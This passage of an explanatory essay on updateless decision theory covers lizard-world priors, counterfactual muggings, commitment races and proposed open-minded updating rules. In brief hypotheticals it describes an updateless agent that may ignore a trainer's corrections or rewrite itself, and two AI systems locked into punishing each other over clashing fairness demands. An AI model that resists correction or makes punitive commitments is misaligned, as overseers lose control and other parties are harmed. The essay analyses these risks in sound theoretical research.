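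In this example the lizards only make an updateless agent behave like an updateful one. Other strange worlds could make it do worse. Suppose the gardener's prior includes, with probability 0.001, a world whose inhabitants give 2,000 units of utility to anyone who would leave seedlings uncovered on Earth after a frost warning. By her original prior, covering them after a warning was worth 1.4 more than leaving them uncovered (2.4 against 1), or about 1.399 more after making room for the new world. The reward adds 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 to the value of leaving them uncovered. An updateless gardener therefore leaves the seedlings uncovered after a warning, and two times in three the frost kills them. An updateful gardener sees that she is in her own garden, so she covers them. If the reward is for each night separately, the updateless gardener does the same after every warning, however many seedlings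 she loses.

The two procedures agreed about the gardener's original problem, but one odd world with a probability of 0.001 is enough to make them disagree. The proof that they coincide therefore depends on the agent's entire prior, including worlds unrelated to the problem.

Lizard worlds don't always determine the agent's policy, however. A reader of the essay pointed out that for every world that rewards some behaviour, there may be another that punishes it. If the gardener's prior also includes a world with a probability of 0.0005 that takes away 2,000 units for leaving seedlings uncovered, the net contribution falls from 2 to 1, and she goes back to covering them. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem. His revised claim was that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably face many situations where other possibilities influence it more than what it knows about its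 own branch, unless someone designed the prior with this danger in mind.

There is also a limit to what the lizards can cost. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are the only candidates. The updateless agent chose its policy because no other has a higher total, so anything the policy loses on Earth, weighted by w_E, must be made up in Lizard World, weighted by w_L. Its loss on Earth, compared with the best policy for Earth alone, can therefore be at most

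(w_L / w_E) × the largest reward the lizards can give.

If utilities run from 0 to 1 and Lizard World is a thousandth as probable as Earth, the agent loses at most 0.001. But a broad prior covers so many worlds that any one of them, including Earth, gets very little probability when described in full. A world that rewards some simple behaviour wherever it occurs may well be more probable than Earth, and then bounding utility doesn't protect the agent. Demski considered the partial answer that if the lizards judge conduct in many worlds and their total reward is capped, the share that depends on Earth may be small. Yet they might reward only agents that refuse muggings in every world they judge, and then a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

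### When an agent cannot act on what it learns about its values

Another commenter doubted that UDT has any trouble with learning, and Demski answered with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are worth making. The agent gives each of the two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 and finds out which is true before it makes anything. Puppies are worth 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. Rainbows are easier to make, so they are worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise.

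If the agent cares only about what it makes in the world it is in, its best policy is to make the product that is valuable there. But under each hypothesis, the favoured product might be valuable in both worlds, including the one where the other hypothesis holds. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Values confined to one world | Values that extend to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
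| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

The figure of 100 for always making rainbows is the 0.5 probability that rainbows are valuable, multiplied by their total value of 200 (100 in each of the two worlds). An updateless agent with values of this kind makes rainbows even after it discovers that only puppies matter, whereas an updateful agent makes puppies after the same discovery.

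The commenter couldn't see how it made sense to value paperclips in a world where one values staples. Demski replied that an agent might, for instance, care about mathematical facts, some of which describe what happens in other possible worlds. He added that his argument holds even if such hypotheses are nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which he thinks is hard to remove without learning. An agent that cared about both worlds might regard the result as a sensible trade, but it is a problem for an agent that gave these hypotheses weight only because it started out knowing very little.

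### Whether the Bayesian has the same problem

Dai asked whether any of this is special to UDT. A Bayesian might start out nearly certain that a God who never intervenes in the world rewards people after death for not eating apples, and it would then never eat one. He argued that a reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability and would solve the updateless agent's problem in the same way.

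Demski answered that an updateless agent has the Bayesian's problem and a second that is harder to fix. An updateful agent has three defences against the apple-hating God. First, the hypothesis comes with likelihoods, so evidence can count against it. Second, a prior that favours simple hypotheses should either penalize this one from the start or give it sensible likelihoods. Third, someone training the agent can directly correct its value estimates. He thinks none of these helps against Lizard World, where only the prior probability matters.

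Evidence is a limited defence, because the hypothesis of a God who never intervenes may predict exactly the same observations as the hypothesis of no God. For a similar reason, evidence could not overturn the prior under which AIXI risked hell. But if the God hypothesis also predicts rain on nine Sundays in ten, and its rival predicts rain on three in ten, each dry Sunday divides the odds on this God by seven. After ten dry Sundays, an updateful agent can eat apples without worrying.

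An updateless agent with the same prior also eats them. This God rewards people only in worlds where he exists, and worlds with both such a God and ten dry Sundays have very little prior weight. So likelihoods ordinarily matter to an updateless agent. They stop mattering when a God would reward what the agent does in worlds where there is no such God. The lizards offer rewards of that sort, and for those Demski is right that only the prior probability counts.

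A strange hypothesis can mislead an updateful agent only until observation rules it out. It can keep misleading an updateless agent after that, if it implies rewards for the agent's behaviour in other worlds. Demski is right that the updateless agent is worse off in this respect.

It is less clear whether the further problem is also harder to treat. Simplicity may count against Lizard World if the lizards have to single out Earth, though Demski notes that they might reward a general pattern of behaviour instead. An updateless agent would treat a trainer's correction as one more observation, and might already have a policy of ignoring it. A trainer who could edit the agent's prior could remove the lizards from it, but would have to think of them first.

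Dai's answer still holds in principle, since neither agent obeys imaginary beings if its prior gives them little enough weight. But the updateless agent needs a better prior, because its prior has to be good enough before any evidence arrives, whereas experience can correct much of what is wrong with a Bayesian's. Dai didn't claim to have such a prior. He described finding out what our priors are and should be as part of philosophy, and doubted that the difficulty has much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the difficulty is closely related to these philosophical problems.

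In his essay, Demski argues that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason. He is answering an imaginary critic, who says that UDT departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has a good reason. The critic objects that an agent must trust its prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give. But an agent can expect someone else's beliefs, or its own later ones, to be more accurate than its present beliefs without knowing in detail what they are. Someone who has just begun to think about a subject is in that position.

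A theorem in *Understanding Trust* implies that UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, would never strictly prefer to rewrite itself to escape these traps. The theorem assumes fairness, which holds here because the lizards and the weekly mugger respond only to the agent's effective behaviour. By the agent's prior, obeying the lizards is the best it can do. A less capable agent, which can't compare every policy, might still rewrite itself because it misjudges its options. In 2024, Demski expected an updateless agent to notice the problem and rewrite itself, reasoning that if he could see that UDT has difficulty learning, a rational agent could see it too.

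### Two drivers who commit too early

An updateless agent can be wrong about the other players. In chicken, an updateless driver whose policy is to dare no matter what it sees gets a payoff of 5 against an opponent who foresees this and swerves, but 0 against one who dares regardless.

If the driver assigns probability q to the first kind of opponent and 1 − q to the second, always daring is worth 5q by its prior. Watching the other driver and giving way if necessary is worth 1, because the first kind of opponent will dare against anyone who gives way. The driver therefore commits to daring if q is above 0.2. If two such drivers meet, each with q at 0.5, each expects 2.5 from its policy, but both dare and get nothing. Each was the second kind of opponent all along, and neither policy includes swerving when the driver discovers this.

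The same crash can happen in every round of a repeated game. With a discount factor of 0.9, each driver expects a total of 25 from always daring and 10 from always giving way, but actually gets zero. Either driver could plan to give way after ten crashes. But if it believes the other driver would foresee this and keep daring into an eleventh round, the plan is no better under its prior than giving way at the start.

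Kokotajlo calls the pressure on each side to commit before the other does a "commitment race". *The Commitment Races problem* explains that who comes first depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that gives in to any commitment it knows of has a reason to make its own commitments before it learns of anyone else's, and becoming updateless is a way of making many at once. Even thinking about the opponent's likely move can reveal that the opponent will dare, so agents are under pressure to commit before thinking much. Demski's earlier essay, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

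Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a foolish commitment. It would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing early, and the benefit of committing early would lead it to commit sooner than it otherwise should, when it may be less wise than it will be later. He recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

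His example of a disaster involves two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. The first objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they must divide $100, and the second system can use at most $50. Under the Nash solution, each gets $50. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If each prefers the standard that favours it, the first demands $66.67 and the second demands $50, for a total of $116.67. Each believes its demand is fair and has committed to punishing the other. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk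 (CLR) gives a simpler case, in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

One commenter on Soto's essay doubted that updateless agents can be in a race at all, arguing that an agent calculating its decision only discovers what the decision was always going to be, so neither of two such agents can be said to decide first. Soto accepted that the answer is in some sense already fixed, but neither agent knows it in advance. If an agent believes that its own aggression makes the other more likely to yield, it can have a reason to stop thinking and be aggressive. The race could not start if both agents believed that the other's action was independent of their own.

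*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author thought the proposal might still prevent a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster, but that it no longer showed the race itself was easy to avoid.

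### Learning and strategic advantage

Soto sees commitment races as one case of a trade-off between the benefits of learning something and the strategic benefits of not letting it affect one's choices. In his example, an agent might need to know whether the trillionth digit of π is even or odd for a quiz show, but a mugger might use the same digit in place of a coin.

Suppose the quiz pays $300 for the right answer, and the mugger asks for $100 or offers $1,000, as in the original mugging. An agent that lets the digit decide both choices wins the quiz and refuses the mugger, for a total of $300. An agent that ignores the digit in both guesses right half the time and pays the mugger, for an expected $150 + $450 = $600. An agent that uses the digit in the quiz but ignores it in the mugging does better than either, with an expected $750.

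So there is no trade-off if the agent can list the situations it might face, because a good policy then already specifies when to respond to the digit, as Yudkowsky's reply to Soto implies. Soto points out that agents usually can't list those situations in advance, or foresee what a fact might be useful for. Even when they can, their prior may mislead them. Each of the two drivers could have adopted a policy of watching and responding, but rejected it because of a mistaken belief about the other.

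He also compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximize their expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet on a fair coin flip that either triples the stake or loses it. Staking everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 1.5 a round, or by about 58 over ten rounds, but leaves the gambler with nothing 1,023 times in 1,024. Gamblers who stake only part of their money survive longer, and Soto thinks that agents which keep responding to what they learn might likewise outlast agents that bet everything on their prior. He offers this tentatively, since updateful agents might lose most of what they have to players who exploit them. The comparison also leaves out that an updateless agent could prefer cautious bets, though it still couldn't protect itself against errors its prior gives it no reason to expect.

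Soto mentions unpublished work by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, which would show that updateless policies are not too hard to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that there isn't too much information an agent would be better off not learning. Soto calls such information "information traps", by analogy with the exploration traps of learning theory. In an exploration trap, trying something unknown, such as opening a door, may do permanent damage. Letting one's choices depend on a fact may also do permanent damage if another player can exploit that dependence. An agent that updates is exposed to any information traps that exist, while one that doesn't stays entrenched in its initial beliefs, and Soto doesn't think an agent can avoid both problems. He allows that information traps may be rare and that sensible agents may learn to recognize which kinds of thinking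 are usually safe.

Demski argues in his essay that an updateless agent can't learn what to do in its own branch if payoffs in another branch depend forever on what it does, as they do with the weekly mugger. Theorists studying how such an agent learns may therefore need to assume that this dependence is limited, much as they assume there are no deadly traps when they study exploration. Demski doesn't think either assumption is guaranteed to hold in reality.

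Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent can't hold perfectly to its prior and also learn. Learning requires it to eventually act on something like a posterior, which it can't do if its choices stay tied forever to a world that turned out not to be actual. She found this somewhat similar to the problem of irreversible actions, where being careful means relying on the prior and so missing some opportunities. The player who gave the punisher a probability of 0.6 was careful in this way and never found out that its opponent was a pushover. That player would have changed its behaviour at once if someone had told it the truth, whereas the agent that pays the weekly mugger has known the truth since the first visit and still pays.

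## Rules that update on some things and not others

Kosoy argued that an agent can't both hold perfectly to its prior and learn. If so, it might let some information change its probabilities and ignore the rest. The LessWrong tag page *Open-minded updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, uses that name for attempts to let probabilities change in some ways without fully updating on evidence. The proposals differ in which information can change the probabilities and when, so they avoid different traps.

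### Thinking for a while, then fixing a policy

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) concerns an agent that is uncertain about both mathematics and the world. It reasons with a logical inductor, an idealized program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Let Pₙ be the probabilities after n steps. An updateful agent would run all n steps and take the best action according to Pₙ. Under policy selection, the agent uses its probabilities after a much smaller number of steps, f(n), to choose a policy, a program that takes Pₙ as input and returns an action. It then finishes the n steps and takes the action the policy returns.

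If n is a million and f(n) is its base-2 logarithm, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps. It still does the rest of the thinking, but can use the results only as the policy allows.

Suppose a mugger uses a digit of π that takes 1,000 steps to calculate. If the agent chooses its policy after 20 steps, it still gives each value a probability of 0.5, so it chooses to pay whatever it later finds out. If it waited for 5,000 steps, it would know the digit and would refuse to pay if the digit had the losing value. Stopping sooner lets the agent pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but it then chooses its policy with cruder beliefs, which give weight to possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out.

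The right stopping time also depends on the other party. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent gets the $1 million if it fixes its policy before it can work out the prediction, and early enough for the predictor to repeat the calculation that selected the policy.

Sometimes the agent can't stop updating early enough. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant them. But its starting information may already include facts about itself or sense data that prove it exists, and then it sees no reason to plant them.

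In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the later ones. Soto replied that each added stage gives more protection against information the agent shouldn't act on, but also makes the earliest stage take more silly decisions. He doesn't think the problem has a general solution. An agent that stops too early or too late will have updated on too little or too much, and it could be sure of avoiding both only if it already knew which information it wanted to use. Demski would instead look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about.

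Policy selection fails for a different reason on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally picks an untried policy at random to learn about it. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge is worth 10, but if the agent crosses while experimenting, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is worth 0. It would then choose to stay, so it would cross only when experimenting, and crossing really would be worth 0. The claim is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim. The agent therefore concludes that crossing is worth 0, so it stays and gets 5, and whenever it crosses as an experiment, the troll blows up the bridge.

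A smaller f(n) only delays the result, because any f(n) that keeps growing eventually gives the agent time to find the proof. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it.

### Revising the prior without conditioning

An agent may also commit to a bad policy because it hasn't thought of some possibility. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin address this in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever she sees and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. She then thinks for the first time of a "crazy" predictor, one that dares whatever her policy is.

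A closed-mindedly updateless Alice ignores the new possibility, keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-mindedly updateless Alice asks what probability she should have given a crazy predictor at the start, then follows the policy that is best under that revised prior. If that probability is p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving after a dare is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1.

She still doesn't treat the dare as evidence about which predictor she faces. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. The normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she must be facing the crazy one, and she crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever p was. Open-mindedness therefore protects Alice from the consequences of overlooking a possibility only if she thinks it deserved enough weight.

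It also gives a normal predictor a way to exploit her. If she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, a normal one can dare to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a version of the rule that ignores a new possibility whenever taking it into account would make the agent exploitable in this way. That version always dares, which gives an expected payoff of −5 if p is 0.5, while swerving would give −1. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable version.

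They leave open how Alice should arrive at p. Philosophers dispute even the rule that she should keep the ratios between her old hypotheses' probabilities, because becoming aware of a new possibility may also be evidence about the old ones. Macé, Clifton and Kollin think an agent should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments if it discovers better principles for setting priors, but leave that for future work.

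Demski takes up this idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates. The AI will be able to work out which is correct. If it instead sticks to an even mixture of the two, it may do something catastrophic according to the correct one. The designers would therefore want it to update on which prior is correct. Demski thinks people are in much the same position as this AI.

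An agent that revises its prior in these ways still keeps paying the weekly mugger who tosses one coin. It considered both results from the start and reasonably gave each a probability of 0.5, so it has nothing to revise. It could, however, escape the trap in Lizard World by deciding that its prior gave the lizards too much probability.

An open-minded agent may also have reasons to become closed-minded. Reconsidering takes computing power, and the agent may expect to acquire beliefs that it doesn't endorse now. Other players may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment and so brings back the pressure to commit early.

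### Letting evidence in after a delay

Demski's essay also defines two conditions about ordinary evidence. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have after conditioning on its first n observations.

An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every n, it eventually behaves like an updateless agent with prior Pₙ, meaning there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ. The same actions must therefore eventually be optimal under the original prior P₀ and each updated prior.

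In the single-coin mugging, suppose the coin's result is the first observation. Paying every week is then the best policy under the original prior, P₀, but refusing every week is best under P₁, which is updated on the result, so no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT's condition. Learning-UDT therefore requires a prior that limits the dependence between branches, which is the assumption Demski thought theorists might need.

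The essay's imaginary critic objects that such a prior is delusional unless reality has the same limit. Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many specific connections between branches at once, so real agents might satisfy some version of the condition automatically.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent acts at each time t as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week and f(t) is t/10, rounded down. For the first nine weeks it uses P₀, so it pays the single-coin mugger. From week 10 its prior includes the coin's result, so paying is worth −$100 and it refuses from then on, having lost $900. It would have lost more with a slower f(t), but because f(t) grows without limit, the prior must eventually include the result.

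If the mugger tosses a new coin each week, the same agent can go on paying. In week 100 it uses its beliefs from week 10, which contain nothing about the latest toss. If it had learned enough about the mugger by week 10, it expects to gain by paying. It also stops obeying the lizards once its prior includes enough evidence that it lives on Earth.

Demski wants an agent that learns slowly enough to pay in the mugging with new coins, but the definition doesn't require this. Setting f(t) equal to t also satisfies the definition, and it makes the agent fully updateful.

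The delay also brings back dynamic inconsistency. In week nine, the agent still uses P₀ and would like to bind itself to keep paying, but in week ten it refuses to pay. In repeated chicken, an opponent can keep daring until the agent accepts that the opponent always dares, at which point the agent gives way. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in ways that seem bad. He doesn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality, and he leaves open when UDT would satisfy it.

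### Letting hypotheses bargain

A different approach limits how much the agent gives up in one branch to gain in another. In a rough illustration from the same essay, the agent starts with $500 and the mugger comes five times, using a single coin throughout. Each payment costs $100 in the heads branch and earns $10,000 in the tails branch. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, rather than its expected wealth.

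| Number of payments | Final wealth after tails | Final wealth after heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. This treats the branches as parties to a Nash bargain who each get nothing if they fail to agree. But without an agreement, the heads branch would keep its $500, and it gets nothing in return for paying. Demski acknowledges that the heads branch has no reason to join the bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger deal.

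In November 2025 he proposed a definite rule, *Geometric UDT*. It divides the prior into hypotheses and uses the policy of an updateful agent as the fallback, meaning what happens if the hypotheses can't agree. Let V(π, h) be the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis h is true, and let β be the fallback. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

∏ₕ [V(π, h) − V(β, h)],

the product of every hypothesis's gain over the fallback. A reader pointed out that two losses multiplied together give a positive number, so the agent must consider only policies under which no hypothesis loses. Demski also suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight in the product, so that the result depends less on how one divides the prior.

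His main example is the agent that will discover whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, with each hypothesis starting at probability 0.5. The tables below show the value under each hypothesis separately, because the expected values alone don't show which hypothesis gains and which loses. In the first table, what the agent makes counts toward a hypothesis only in the world where that hypothesis is true.

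| Policy | If puppies are valuable | If rainbows are valuable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make the worthless product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the valuable product | 90 | 100 | 95 |

In the second table, each hypothesis also values what the agent makes, or would make, in the other world.

| Policy | If puppies are valuable | If rainbows are valuable | Expected value |
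|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Unlike plain UDT, Geometric UDT doesn't always make rainbows here, because that would yield nothing under the puppy hypothesis, where the updateful fallback guarantees 90. Splitting production differently can't improve the outcome under both hypotheses, since more puppies mean fewer rainbows. The agent therefore does no better than the fallback, and accepts an expected value of 95 instead of 100.

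With other payoffs, an exchange between the two worlds can benefit both hypotheses. Suppose puppies made in the rainbow world are worth 120, and rainbows made in the puppy world are worth 130. If the agent makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, each hypothesis's payoff is 30 higher than under the fallback. An updateful agent would miss this improvement because it considers only the world it is in.

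The policy chosen by bargaining also maximizes expected utility under some prior, though perhaps not the agent's own. In the second table, that prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 and rainbows 9/19, so all four policies have the same expected utility, about 94.7. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and the original even odds the "honest" one.

A reader replied that the agent should always make rainbows in the second case. The reader's argument was that rainbows are easier to make, and that the agent has no reason to find out which world it is in if the answer makes no difference to value under either hypothesis. Demski agreed, provided the even odds fully describe what the agent wants. But he had in mind an agent whose true values are unknown, and argued that Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they are.

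That is true only in comparison with the updateful policy, because Geometric UDT does at least as well as that policy under either hypothesis. If rainbows are valuable, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT gets only 100. Geometric UDT keeps the agent from completely ignoring its true values, but it gets a lower average. In a draft he posted below his reply, Demski seemed to accept that the usual case for learning one's values assumes that they don't extend to other worlds. But he doesn't want to exclude values that do, because human values may be like that.

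The rule also fails when two hypotheses are direct opposites. Suppose marigolds are good under one hypothesis and equally bad under another. Any change that helps one hurts the other, so the only way to hurt neither is to leave marigolds alone, which gives both a gain of zero. The product is then zero however much the other hypotheses gain, so the agent is indifferent between a large improvement for them and none. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback without hurting one of them. Demski thinks this will often happen with machine learning. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values.

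The result also depends on how we divide the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in the counterfactual mugging, the agent falls back on refusing, because paying only loses money under the heads hypothesis. If a single hypothesis covers both results, the expected gain from paying is $450, so the agent pays.

Demski develops this in *coherent care* (2026), where the division represents what the agent might turn out to care about. The two extremes of his unfinished view are ordinary UDT, which comes from a single undivided hypothesis, and fully updateful behaviour, which comes from a fine enough division.

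The same essay briefly suggests another form of open-minded updatelessness, in which the agent's state when it chooses includes both its prior and its posterior. The agent could then distinguish a mugging with a fair coin from one with a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, even after seeing heads in both.

### Updating on calculation but not on observation

A reader of Soto's essay proposed a simpler division, in which the agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it wouldn't feel pressure to commit before working out what an opponent will do. It would still pay a mugger who tossed a physical coin. It would refuse if the mugger used a digit of π that it had calculated, but the reader didn't expect such muggings to be common.

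Soto objected that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information, because an agent learns the same fact whether it calculates a digit of π or reads it on a screen. The reader replied that the line is clear enough for an agent with a prior over universes and a defined observation channel, since whatever comes through the channel counts as observation and whatever the agent works out internally counts as calculation.

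Soto's second objection seems more serious. Even if all agents drew the line in the same place, some might not give up the advantages of being updateless about logic. If an agent did give them up, an opponent in chicken could commit to daring and rely on the agent to work this out and swerve. The agent would also take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. The reader suggested that the agent could make binding commitments in such cases. Soto answered that it would have to make them before it had thought much, so they might be bad.

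Kosoy holds a similar view. In her comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, she recommends that an agent keep its prior about physics while learning about logic. Such an agent would keep paying the weekly mugger on a coin toss but eventually stop paying on a reused digit of π. She has formalized the idea as a no-regret condition, which compares how well an agent does in the long run with the best it could have done. She believes this condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

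### Keeping account of the other branches

Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism lets an agent update on everything it observes but changes how it updates. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. A hypothesis can therefore describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open, which helps when the world is too complex for the agent to describe exactly.

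For a problem with a predictor, the agent can use a hypothesis that allows any prediction but assigns infinite utility if the prediction is wrong. The agent never observes a wrong prediction, so its experience can't contradict this hypothesis. Because it plans for the worst case, and an infinite payoff is never the worst case, it plans as if the prediction will be right.

If the agent only conditioned every distribution on heads, it would forget the tails branch and refuse the mugger. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps a multiplier, which is the prior probability of the branch the agent is in, and a constant, which is the expected utility from the branches that didn't occur. In the original mugging, the multiplier after heads is 0.5. The constant is 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 if the predictor expected payment, and zero if it expected refusal.

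| Action after heads | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 | Infinite | $450 |
| Refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays, and its worst case equals the $450 that an updateless agent calculates. The extra numbers ensure that it carries out the policy it judged best at the start, so it also keeps paying the weekly mugger. The payoff it credits to the tails branch is as large in week 100 as in week 1.

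The method has trouble when a payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. In transparent Newcomb, suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If it wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty and the agent can't prove it wrong, so the worst case includes a wrong prediction. The method works if the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, because an agent that sees one can disprove the prediction by leaving the $1,000. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction would also let the agent test the prediction. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts on the theory, includes a repeated, noisy version of Newcomb's problem.

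### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it updates on | What it holds fixed | Trap it removes | Trap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy selection | Calculation before the stopping time | The policy chosen then | Losing out because of facts it calculates later | Choosing a policy too early; Troll Bridge |
| Open-minded updatelessness | New possibilities and better principles for setting priors | The revised prior, whatever the evidence | Commitments made before it thought of a possibility | The weekly mugger; opponents who raise a possibility to exploit it |
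| Learning-UDT | Evidence, but only where the original prior comes to agree | The original prior, which it restricts | Priors that prevent learning | No agent can satisfy it with the weekly mugger |
| Eventual Learning | All evidence, after a delay | The older prior, during the delay | The weekly mugger; Lizard World | Wanting to bind itself; opponents who can wait |
| Geometric UDT | Evidence, through the fallback | The policy reached by bargaining | Ignoring the hypothesis that turns out to be true | Directly opposed hypotheses |
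| Calculation only | Results of its own calculations | The prior over what it might observe | Pressure to commit before thinking | The weekly mugger with a physical coin; yielding to commitments it has calculated |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Every observation | The original policy, through the two extra numbers | Abandoning the original plan | The weekly mugger; predictions it can never test |

These rules do little to help the player who cooperates forever with a pushover. Updating on evidence later makes no difference if no useful evidence arrives, and bargaining from an updateful fallback doesn't help because testing the opponent lowers the player's payoff under the punisher hypothesis. The open-minded player might still escape by deciding that its prior probability for the punisher should have been less than 5/9.
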